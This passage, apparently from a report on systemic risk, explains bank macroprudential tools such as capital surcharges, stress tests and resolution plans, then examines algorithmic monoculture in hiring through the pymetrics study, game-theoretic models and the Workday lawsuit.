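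A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for a large sample of banks. Suppose a bank has 3% of the total for size, 2% for connections, 4% for services that are hard to replace, 3% for complexity and 1.5% for cross-border activity. Its overall score is the average, 2.7%, or 270 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Banks that score at least 130 are put on the list. Scores from 230 to 329 fall in the second of five buckets, so this bank would face a surcharge of extra common equity equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The surcharge ranges from 1% in the first bucket to 3.5% in the fifth.

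The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national authorities, publishes its list of global systemically important banks every November. The Chinese business news service 第一财经 (Yicai), in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), reported that the latest list has the same 29 banks as the previous year's. JPMorgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket, and the fifth is empty. BNP Paribas moved up from the second bucket to the third, while Japan's MUFG moved down from the second to the first. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a move up raises a bank's capital requirement only after about fourteen months, but a move down normally takes effect immediately.

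Outsiders can check much of the arithmetic because the Basel Committee publishes the banks' indicators and the totals behind the scores, as it did for the previous list (Basel Committee, 2025). One weakness of the method is that scores are shares of a total, so none would change if every bank doubled in size. The scores also don't depend on whether banks own the same assets, which caused the trouble in the fire-sale example. Thirty identical medium-sized banks could all fall below the threshold and still sell the same assets at the same time.

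The United States also applies a second formula that uses fixed reference values instead of shares, so a US bank's score can rise as the whole industry grows. Each bank faces the higher of the two surcharges. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported in December that six US banks faced higher surcharges under US rules than under the Basel method, although reforms by the Federal Reserve could narrow the difference.

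### Stress tests, resolution plans and emergency lending

In a stress test, regulators describe a severe recession and estimate how much each bank would lose. The Federal Reserve uses the results to set part of the capital requirement for large US banks. All the biggest banks had enough capital to pass in June 2026, Law360 reported in *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*.

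A stress test isn't system-wide just because it puts many banks through the same recession. Brunnermeier and colleagues objected that standard stress tests apply an outside shock to each bank and leave out the effects of the banks' responses. In the fire-sale example, such a test would include the first loss of 1 but miss the second loss of 0.75.

The Bank of England tried to fill this gap in an exercise that it completed in 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. Each firm explained what it would do after a sudden market shock. The Bank then combined the answers and found that some of the plans were incompatible. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them. Each plan might have looked reasonable to the firm's own risk committee. The exercise was voluntary and exploratory, and the Bank did not use it to set any firm's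 capital requirements.

On September 30, 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its stress test models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve (2026) said it aimed to make the tests more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile. Banks have a fair complaint when their requirements jump from year to year for reasons they can't see. But with averaging, if a bank's projected loss rises from 3% to 5% of risk-weighted assets, only 4% counts in the first year. Banks that know the models well may also choose assets that do well in the test, and so end up holding similar assets.

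A bank has to write a resolution plan explaining how authorities could close it or break it up if it fails, while keeping its essential services running. The largest banks must also have enough equity and long-term debt to absorb losses of at least 18% of risk-weighted assets. In a resolution, authorities can cancel some of the debt or turn it into shares, so that investors pay for the rescue instead of taxpayers. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), senior regulators from the countries involved review whether each plan would work.

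Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse, which was on the FSB's list. When customers fled the bank in March 2023, the Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with emergency loans and a state guarantee of up to 9 billion francs against losses. They feared that carrying out the plan would spread the panic. The same month, the US authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, a lender with about $200 billion in assets that was not on the list. The plans may have given officials more options, but officials in both cases doubted that an ordinary failure would stay contained.

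As the lender of last resort, a central bank can often stop a panic by lending to banks that are short of cash. Traditionally, it lends to solvent banks against good collateral. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider three alternatives. Banks could hold far more government debt, but they would then lend less to everyone else. They could buy private insurance, but a general crisis might bankrupt the insurer, as it nearly did AIG in 2008. Governments could also insure the loans. Central bank lending and government insurance both create moral hazard, meaning that banks may take more risk because they expect help. The capital rules partly make banks pay for that help in advance.

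Each of these tools depends on information and legal powers that no single bank has:

| Tool | Data that firms must report | Legal power | What the authority has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countercyclical buffer | Lending to households and businesses | Raise and release capital requirements | Credit across the country, including from non-banks |
| Surcharge for important banks | The 13 indicators, on common definitions | Set different requirements for different banks | Totals for a worldwide sample |
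| System-wide stress test | Holdings, debts and planned reactions | Obtain confidential data from many kinds of firm | Which firms would sell or stop lending at the same time |
| Resolution plan | Legal structure, debts and essential services | Take over a bank and impose losses on investors | Operations in every major country where the bank works |
| Lender of last resort | Collateral and solvency | Create money and lend it | Whether one bank or the whole market is short of cash |

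The medical clinics in the earlier example couldn't assess how a faulty update would affect everyone else. A bank regulator can at least try to make the equivalent assessment for the financial system, because firms have to answer its questions and it can change what all of them do.

### Evidence that the tools work

Financial crises are too rare to measure whether the tools prevent them, so most research measures whether the tools slow lending. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (2020), an IMF working paper by Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, tighter policy reduced credit by a statistically significant amount, though the effect varied a lot between tools. The effect on house prices was weaker and less certain. The paper also found leakage, meaning that some borrowing moved to places the rules did not reach.

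Cause and effect are hard to separate in studies that compare countries, because governments tend to tighten policy when credit is already growing fast. Spain offers better evidence. From 2000, Spanish banks had to set aside money in good years for loan losses that had not yet appeared, which worked much like a countercyclical buffer. The rule affected some banks more than others, and Spain's credit register records loans to individual firms. Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, could therefore compare how different banks lent to similar borrowers.

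When the crisis came, an additional buffer of one percentage point increased the credit available to a firm by about 9 percentage points. Employment at the firm was about 6 points higher and its chance of survival 1 point higher. During the boom, however, firms that got less credit from one bank mostly found it at another, so the rule did little to restrain total borrowing. The buffers were too small to prevent a huge property crash, and Spain needed European help for its banks in 2012.

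The COVID-19 pandemic was the first worldwide test of the new buffers. On March 11, 2020, the Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero and cancelled an increase to 2% planned for December. It estimated that the freed capital could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, 13 times the banks' net lending to businesses in 2019. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, and Hong Kong cut its buffer from 2% to 1%.

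Banks kept lending through the worst of the pandemic, a clear improvement on 2008. It is hard to tell how much the buffers contributed, because governments were also guaranteeing business loans, central banks were lending at low rates, and supervisors were pressing banks not to pay dividends.

*Caution: do not cross!* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022) ran a more precise test by comparing banks that lent to the same European firms. It found that banks with little capital above their required buffers lent less. Some of their borrowers could not replace the credit and employed fewer people as a result, though state guarantees softened the effect. Banks were supposed to be able to run down most of these buffers in a crisis, but they treated them as a minimum.

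The result strengthens the case for buffers that an authority can release. A bank that dips into a permanent buffer faces restrictions on dividends and may look weak to investors, whereas releasing a countercyclical buffer lowers the requirement for all banks. Brunnermeier and colleagues had noticed the same problem during the financial crisis, when the official minimum for one broad measure of capital was 4%, but no major bank dared to go much below 7% or 8% because investors would have punished it sooner than supervisors would.

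### Buffers that came too late

The United States and most euro-area countries had kept their countercyclical capital buffers at zero, so in March 2020 the United States had nothing to release from this buffer and the euro area had little. Euro-area authorities freed a little over €20 billion by reducing several types of buffer, a modest sum for a banking system with assets of more than €30 trillion.

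This was partly because of the hesitation that Brunnermeier and colleagues had predicted, and partly because the credit gap is designed to detect credit booms and the pandemic did not follow one. Several authorities have since decided to keep a positive buffer even in normal times, so that they can release it whatever causes the next crisis. This makes the tool less dependent on good forecasting, but authorities must ask banks for more capital in years when nothing seems wrong, which is when banks will press hard for lower requirements.

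### Gaming the risk weights

Since about 2007, large banks in many countries have been allowed to calculate some risk weights with their own models. Regulators wanted capital requirements to reflect risk more accurately, but a bank that reports less risk needs less capital. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used German loan data from when banks were switching to this approach. They found that banks systematically underreported risk on loans covered by their models, and did so more when they had more to gain.

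The final part of Basel III limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own risk models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what they would be under the regulators' standard weights. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank has to use 72.5. At a capital requirement of 10%, it needs equity of 7.25 instead of 6. A bank whose models give 80 is unaffected, even if the correct figure is 95. The EU began phasing in this "output floor" in 2025, and the full 72.5% is due in 2030.

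Risk weights can understate danger to the financial system even when banks don't game them. Brunnermeier and colleagues compare a bank that owns top-rated assets with one that owns riskier loans and holds more capital against them. The first bank looks safer on its own but can pose more danger to the system, because many of the top-rated assets before 2008 were mortgage securities that would lose value only in a general crisis, when every other owner would be selling too. The riskier loans were more likely to go bad one at a time. Standard weights also give all banks a reason to prefer the same assets, so a floor that reduces gaming could make banks slightly more alike.

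Banks can game the surcharge for important banks in a simpler way. As the FSB notes, most banks report their figures as of December 31. A bank near the boundary between two buckets can therefore lower its score by cutting back some business in December and resuming it in January. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

### Activity outside the banks

Tougher rules for banks also give business a reason to move outside banking, which Brunnermeier and colleagues call the boundary problem. An effective macroprudential rule stops firms from doing something profitable, so the firms or their customers look for a way around it. The FSB reported that non-bank finance, which includes investment funds, insurers and pension funds, reached $256.8 trillion worldwide in 2024 after growing twice as fast as banking that year.

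Much of that growth comes from people saving for retirement and from rising share prices, which increase the value of funds, rather than from avoiding rules. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) estimated the causes of growth in one market, US home loans, where the non-bank share of new lending nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. In their model, heavier regulation of banks accounted for about 60% of the growth and better technology for about 30%. The shift can be partly beneficial, because a lender that doesn't take deposits may be less exposed to a run by depositors. But such a lender often depends on banks for funding, and it can still be forced to sell assets.

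British pension funds provided an example in September 2022. Many had borrowed against government bonds to increase their holdings. When bond prices fell sharply after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, lenders demanded more collateral, and the funds sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England ended the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds over about two weeks. This was the same kind of fire sale described at the start of this section, but by pension funds instead of banks. Capital requirements for banks did not limit the funds' borrowing, though the central bank could still act as an emergency buyer.

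### Who decides that a non-bank is dangerous

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. The decision requires a two-thirds vote, including the chair's.

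In 2013 and 2014, the council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal court cancelled its designation, partly because the council had not weighed the costs. The other three had lost their designations by the end of 2018. The council has designated no other non-bank under this power in more than a decade, as American Banker noted in *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

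The council's guidance has changed direction with each administration. In 2019 it decided to look first at risky activities across the industry and to consider a single company only if that failed. Before designating a company, it would also have to estimate how likely the company was to get into trouble and show that the benefits justified the costs. The 2023 guidance removed these requirements. In March 2026 FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposed to bring them back. The proposal would also raise the threshold for a threat to financial stability from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to ones that could inflict "severe damage" on the economy.

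The argument for starting with activities is reasonable. If hundreds of funds borrow in the same way, designating the largest one leaves the rest free to continue, and may lead the largest to seek a new legal form. Supervision is also expensive, and the council should have to show that it does some good. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the proposed cost-benefit analysis is consistent with the MetLife ruling.

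The council has little power to regulate an activity itself. Under the proposal, it could write to the responsible agency about a risk and ask what the agency planned to do. If no agency has the authority, or the agency does nothing, the council can fall back on designating a company, but only after the extra analysis. The estimate of how likely a company is to fail will also tend to be lowest near the top of a boom, as Crockett argued about risk measures in 2000. A regulator who waits for the estimate to rise may act after the selling has started.

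Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), written with two other advocacy groups, opposed the proposal because it would make dangerous firms harder to designate. The council was still working on a final version in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The published account of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), does not mention a final version. The change may make less practical difference than either side suggests, since the council designated no companies even under the more permissive 2023 guidance.

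## One vendor's hiring algorithms used by many employers

Many employers depend on the same few suppliers of screening software, but nobody keeps a record of which employers share a supplier. A bank regulator, by comparison, can find out which firms own the same assets. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) note that more than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. In May 2023, the customers of one vendor, HireVue, included more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten biggest federal agencies.

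Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. It could harm employers by leading them to hire weaker candidates. It could also harm applicants through systemic rejection, in which every employer they apply to turns them down.

### Two firms and three candidates

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that hiring can get worse when employers share an algorithm, even if nothing goes wrong and the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. This differs from the usual worry about monoculture, which comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field of the same crop.

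In a small version of the model, two firms each hire one of three candidates. The best candidate is worth 1 to either firm and the others are worth 0, but the firms don't know which candidate is best. Each firm gets a ranking, either from its own human adviser or from an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate in its ranking, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate in its own ranking.

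Errors in the rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed number, the dispersion. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use the inverse of this number, so higher means more accurate.) If the human advisers have a dispersion of 0.5, the correct ranking is twice as likely as a ranking with one pair reversed, and eight times as likely as the complete reverse. Across the six possible rankings, an adviser puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, second 28.6% and last 14.3%. The algorithm, with a dispersion of 0.45, does a little better, at 60.5%, 27.2% and 12.3%.

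If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gets the best candidate 60.5% of the time. The other firm gets them only when they are second on the shared list, which happens 27.2% of the time. Since each firm is equally likely to go first, its expected value is

(0.605 + 0.272) / 2 = 0.439.

If both use human advisers, the firm that hires first gets the best candidate 57.1% of the time. When it picks the middle candidate instead (28.6%), the other firm's adviser ranks the best candidate above the worst with a probability of 76.2%. When it picks the worst (14.3%), the other adviser ranks the best above the middle one with a probability of 66.7%. The firm that hires later therefore gets the best candidate with a probability of 0.286 × 0.762 + 0.143 × 0.667 = 0.313, and the expected value for each firm is

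(0.571 + 0.313) / 2 = 0.442.

The same method gives the results when the firms choose differently:

| Expected value for a firm that uses | Other firm uses its adviser | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own adviser | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| The algorithm | 0.465 | 0.439 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 0.439 each, although they would have had 0.442 each if neither had adopted it.

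The loss from sharing an algorithm arises when the second firm hires. If the first firm misses the best candidate, an independent adviser at the second firm picks that candidate 73% of the time. The next name on the shared list is the best candidate only 69% of the time, because a list that fails to rank the best candidate first is more likely to have ranked them far too low. The algorithm's accuracy raises the first firm's chances by 3.4 percentage points, but sharing it lowers the second firm's by 4.1 points.

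The two firms would have the highest combined expected value, 0.895, if one used the algorithm and the other used its adviser. But neither firm wants to be the one with the adviser. A firm that gave up the algorithm would lower its own expected value from 0.439 to 0.430 and create a positive externality for its rival, whose expected value would rise to 0.465.

The loss in this example is less than 1%, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59% and 62% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better with its own adviser. Above it, the extra accuracy would make up for the lost second look. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another example, with evenly spread values and bell-shaped errors. They also found that sharing does no harm under Plackett-Luce, a different standard model of ranking errors. Their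 model shows that a better tool can make employers collectively worse off, but it gives little reason to think the effect is large.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues studied what happens to applicants, using records from pymetrics, a vendor that another company bought in 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

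Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. With about 2,400 applications per position, employers would probably reject most of the applications that weren't recommended without anyone reading them.

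This is a looser monoculture than the one in the two-firm example, because pymetrics used 555 different models for the 1,746 positions. But 12 of the games were the same for everyone, and pymetrics reused a person's results for any application in the next 330 days, so playing badly once could hurt later applications too. The study also found 42 models that more than one employer used, and two employers with the same model would give an applicant exactly the same score.

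### A test that the total passes and the parts fail

US regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths test to look for discrimination in hiring. They compare a group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. If the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant, the hiring process shows adverse impact. This can justify an investigation but does not prove that anyone broke the law.

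Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants, well above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

However, pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Suppose a vendor's algorithms screen 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs. For the first job, they recommend 40 Black and 60 white applicants, a ratio of 0.67. For the second, they recommend 60 Black and 50 white applicants. The pooled ratio is 100 to 110, or 0.91, but this doesn't help the Black applicants for the first job, who may have no interest in the second.

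Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. That is 10.6% after correcting for the false alarms that come from running many tests, and 17.6% without the correction. About 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone through. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

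These results are fairly strong evidence about pymetrics, which had tried to remove bias from each model it produced. They are weaker evidence that monoculture causes racial bias, since the study has no comparable figures for employers that each built their own tools. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the true number of affected applications is probably higher.

### Rejected for every position

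Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from pymetrics. Among those who applied to exactly ten, 4% received none, but that group had only 522 people, so the 4% is about 21 people. More than 84% of applicants applied just once.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, even if all employers decide independently. To allow for this, the study calculates a baseline of independence by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions a person applied to. If three positions reject 40%, 50% and 30% of their applicants, the baseline is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%. This is the chance that all three would reject their applicant if a different, randomly chosen person applied to each.

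The actual rate of systemic rejection was significantly above the baseline for every number of applications. As a rough comparison, if rejections were independent and each had the average probability of 41.8%, the chance of four in a row would be 3%, against the observed 10%, and the chance of ten in a row would be about 0.02%, against 4%. The study's baseline is more precise because it uses the rejection rate for each position.

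However, applicants aren't interchangeable. If half are weak candidates, whom any competent employer rejects 64% of the time, and half are strong candidates, rejected 20% of the time, the average rejection rate is still 42%. But 8.5% of applicants will be rejected four times in a row, almost three times the baseline, even if every employer decides separately with its own methods. Other mixtures could also produce the 4% figure for ten applications. The study did not measure how good the applicants were, so its results can't show how much of the gap comes from sharing a vendor and how much from real differences that separate vendors would also have noticed.

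Bommasani and colleagues support their baseline with data from an earlier experiment, in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants who heard back from nobody closely matched the baseline. But this comparison can't settle the question, because the economists designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the quality differences that could have pushed that share above the baseline.

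The same experiment shows that independent employers can also all reject the same applicant. Companies called back only about a quarter of the fictional applicants, and 28.9% of those who applied four times got no response, compared with 10% who got no recommendation from pymetrics. A high rate of systemic rejection is therefore not in itself evidence of monoculture. These figures don't show that pymetrics was more lenient, because a callback is a later and harder step than passing a screen.

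The researchers also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Because the models always produce the same output for the same game results, pymetrics could run them for jobs people had never applied for. It did this for a random sample of 939 applicants and 495 models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations.

So no one failed every pymetrics model. But passing 52 of 495 models is a rate of only 10.5%, and a person with that rate who picked ten models at random would fail all ten about a third of the time. Some of the 52 might also be for jobs on another continent or in a field the person knows nothing about. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the outcomes had been independent.

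The study covers only one vendor, whose games may work quite differently from software that reads résumés. It also records recommendations instead of final decisions, so it doesn't show how many of the 21 people found a job through another route.

### What one employer's audit could have found

The average employer in the data had about 11 positions and 27,000 applications. If its applicants resembled those in the whole dataset, a typical position would have had about 86 applicants who said they were Black and 342 who said they were white. If 44% of the Black applicants and 58% of the white applicants were recommended, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.76 and the difference would be statistically significant, so a competent audit of that one position would have found the disparity.

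Ordinary organizational risk management could therefore have found and addressed the racial disparities. An employer could have tested each job, identified the one or two that failed, and asked pymetrics for a different model or stopped using its models for those jobs. The employer would have been more likely to notice the disparities than someone looking at the vendor's pooled figures, but it would have needed data on race, which not every client allowed pymetrics to collect.

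An audit of a single employer can't detect systemic rejection, where the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. Suppose two employers each reject 42 of the same 100 applicants. If they decide independently, about 18 people are rejected by both, but if they use the same model, all 42 are. Each employer's audit would show 42 rejections either way, with the same racial ratios and the same accuracy.

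| Question | Could one employer find out? | Could the vendor find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Does a position fail the four-fifths test? | Yes, with enough data on race | Yes, if it tests positions separately |
| Does another employer use the same model? | No | Yes |
| Did other employers reject the same person? | No | Yes, among its own clients |
| Would that person have done the job well? | Only by hiring some people it would normally reject | No |
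| Did that person find work elsewhere? | No | No |

Even if an employer could learn how many people both companies had rejected, it might reasonably be unsure what to do about it, since its own model could be the fairest and most accurate on the market.

### How bad the hiring can get

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) give a reassuring answer to the worry about bad hires in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 model.) The price of anarchy is the best total value that firms could achieve together, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its choice alone. In the example with three candidates, these totals are 0.895 and 0.877, so the ratio is 1.02. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the rankings meet a fairly mild condition, the ratio never exceeds 2, so firms that choose selfishly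 get at least half of the best possible value, for any number of firms and any number of algorithms or advisers.

The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement, one firm at a time. Each person a firm would hire in the best arrangement has either been hired by an earlier firm in the equilibrium or is still available. If those already hired account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the equilibrium has at least half that value because it includes them. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could have tried to get its share of that value by switching to the adviser or algorithm it uses in the best arrangement. In an equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms must already be getting at least that much.

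Losses close to half are possible, but the example that produces them is contrived. It has two excellent candidates among a vast number of useless ones, and an algorithm that always finds the best candidate but ranks everyone else at random. If all firms use this algorithm, one firm hires the best candidate and the others almost certainly hire nobody of value.

The limit of 2 applies when a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places the others. A biased tool can violate this condition. If the wrong order can be up to 25% more likely than the right one, the limit rises to about 2.6, and if it can be up to twice as likely, the limit is 5. If the ranking can be arbitrarily bad, there is no fixed limit.

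The pymetrics data can't show whether real hiring stays within the limit, because they contain no information about how well applicants would have done the job. They also can't show whether the condition holds. The algorithms for the 82 positions with adverse impact might have ranked able Black applicants below less able white ones, but the four-fifths test can't show whether they did, because it doesn't compare people of equal ability.

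The bound also counts only the value of the people firms hire. If a firm replaces one good candidate with an equally good one, the total stays the same, even if the rejected candidate has now been turned down for the twentieth time. The result is a good answer to the fear that monoculture will ruin the quality of hiring, as Kleinberg and colleagues intend, but it has almost no bearing on systemic rejection.

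### Who ends up without a job

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by Hedden and Manish Raghavan (2026) of MIT, the latter also a co-author of the 2021 model, addresses the worry about applicants more directly. The paper argues that if the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture leaves no more people unemployed than a variety of algorithms does. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people miss out under either system. Even under monoculture, a candidate whom one firm rejects may get a job at the next, because the people ranked higher have already found work.

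Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole group. With 90 different algorithms, a candidate can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone who comes second on every list can end up with nothing if each firm has a different favourite. A group could therefore be shut out even if the 90 algorithms are unlikely to share a bias that a single algorithm could easily have. Which system is worse for a group depends on how the algorithms treat it, and Hedden and Raghavan think no general answer is obviously more realistic than another.

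They also don't think that getting past a screening algorithm is worth much to an applicant who doesn't get the job. They compare hiring to a sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still began with a chance to win the championship.

The pymetrics results are compatible with most of this. They concern screening, and other people presumably filled the jobs that the 21 applicants did not get, so the rejections should not be counted as 21 jobs lost to the economy. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions, and the study partly supports this. The researchers could test 1,746 positions because a single company held the records. Getting data from 156 employers with 156 different systems would have been much harder.

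The argument is less convincing about what happens over time. Unemployment does more harm when the same ten people are out of work every year, because long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes employers more reluctant to interview someone. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will take account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings will change. They add that a variety of algorithms can also reject the same people year after year. But pymetrics reused game results for up to 330 days, so an applicant could finish a degree in that time without changing the results its models used for scoring. For people looking for work within a single year, the pymetrics system came fairly close to the rigid monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan regard as a caricature.

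Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that a monoculture may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a shared platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and show the profile to nobody else. They simulated a simplified version of the problem in which people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one that has done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, early bad luck could make them all abandon the better option permanently. Groups that learned separately were collectively more likely to find out which option was better.

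This also gives employers less reason to rely on market forces to correct the problem of overlooked candidates. An employer can profit from hiring good people whom its competitors overlook, but only if it knows they exist. A company that never hires applicants who score below 0.5 will never find out how those applicants would have performed.

### What the vendor could do

Only the vendor can already see the same person's results at many employers. It could count systemic rejections, test for adverse impact at each position, and let applicants replay the games sooner.

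The vendor might also be able to give its clients models that make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, found that a company with a single dataset can sometimes train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. Training usually involves randomness, and if an error comes from that randomness, another training run may well avoid it. Three models that each had an independent 20% chance of misjudging someone would all do so only 0.8% of the time.

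Retraining doesn't help if the data contain nobody like the applicant. The pymetrics models could learn from as few as 50 current employees. If 2% of the people who are good at a job have some unusual combination of traits, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may reject them. With a sample of 250, the chance falls to 0.6%. Cohen and colleagues proved that avoiding errors of this kind generally requires more data.

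Another option is to combine the assessments that different firms would have made. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and found that one ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates selected better people than separate rankings did, and that both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. They are unsure whether anyone would pay to produce all those estimates. With a combined ranking, every employer would also still be using the same list.

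A vendor has limited reason to do any of this voluntarily, because its customers are employers who each want the best model for themselves. The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* may change the incentives. In it, a job-seeker says that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

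On November 10, Workday asked the court not to let applicants sue as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and Workday says each customer switches on and configures the features in dispute. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age discrimination.

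If courts accept Workday's argument, applicants will have to pursue thousands of employers separately, each responsible for only a small part of the pattern. If courts reject the argument, the vendor becomes something like a risk owner for discrimination across all its customers. Neither outcome would do much to help a person whom every employer rejects for reasons unrelated to age, race or another legally protected characteristic.

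### What employers and regulators could do

An employer that changes vendors may not get an independent opinion. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The models were older and the task was not hiring, but employers that screen résumés with language models from different companies could have a similar problem.

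Individual firms could take the easier step of adding some randomness to their screening. Hedden and Raghavan attribute this proposal to the philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study. If each employer sent a random 10% of its rejected applications to a human, somebody who failed ten screens would have a 65% chance of getting at least one application read. This would add about 100 applications to read for the average pymetrics position.

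In return, the employer would learn whether its algorithm was turning away good people. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company in which an algorithm designed to give a chance to candidates whose quality was hard to predict also selected a more diverse group. But their own objection still applies, because having an application read doesn't guarantee a job, and if the number of jobs stays the same, someone else will miss out.

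Regulators could start by changing how existing audits are calculated. New York City has required bias audits of hiring algorithms under a law passed in 2021, but its guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers before testing, as in the test that pymetrics passed. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately, and note that many employers have avoided the law by deciding that it doesn't apply to them. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

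Systemic rejection is harder for regulators to deal with. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission collects anonymous annual totals on the workforces of larger companies, which can't show whether several companies rejected the same person. Its authority covers discrimination against protected groups, and a 2025 executive order has cast doubt on even the use of adverse impact as legal evidence. Market shares are a poor substitute for data on individuals, because two models from one vendor may disagree, and models from rival vendors may reject the same people.

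The most direct solution would be for an agency to obtain linked records from vendors, much as bank regulators collect confidential data from many firms. Bommasani and colleagues suggest this and ask legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right of access. Their own access depended on pymetrics' cooperation and ended on December 31, 2025. They acknowledge that their findings may make other vendors less willing to share data.

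## Financial firms that depend on the same AI and cloud suppliers

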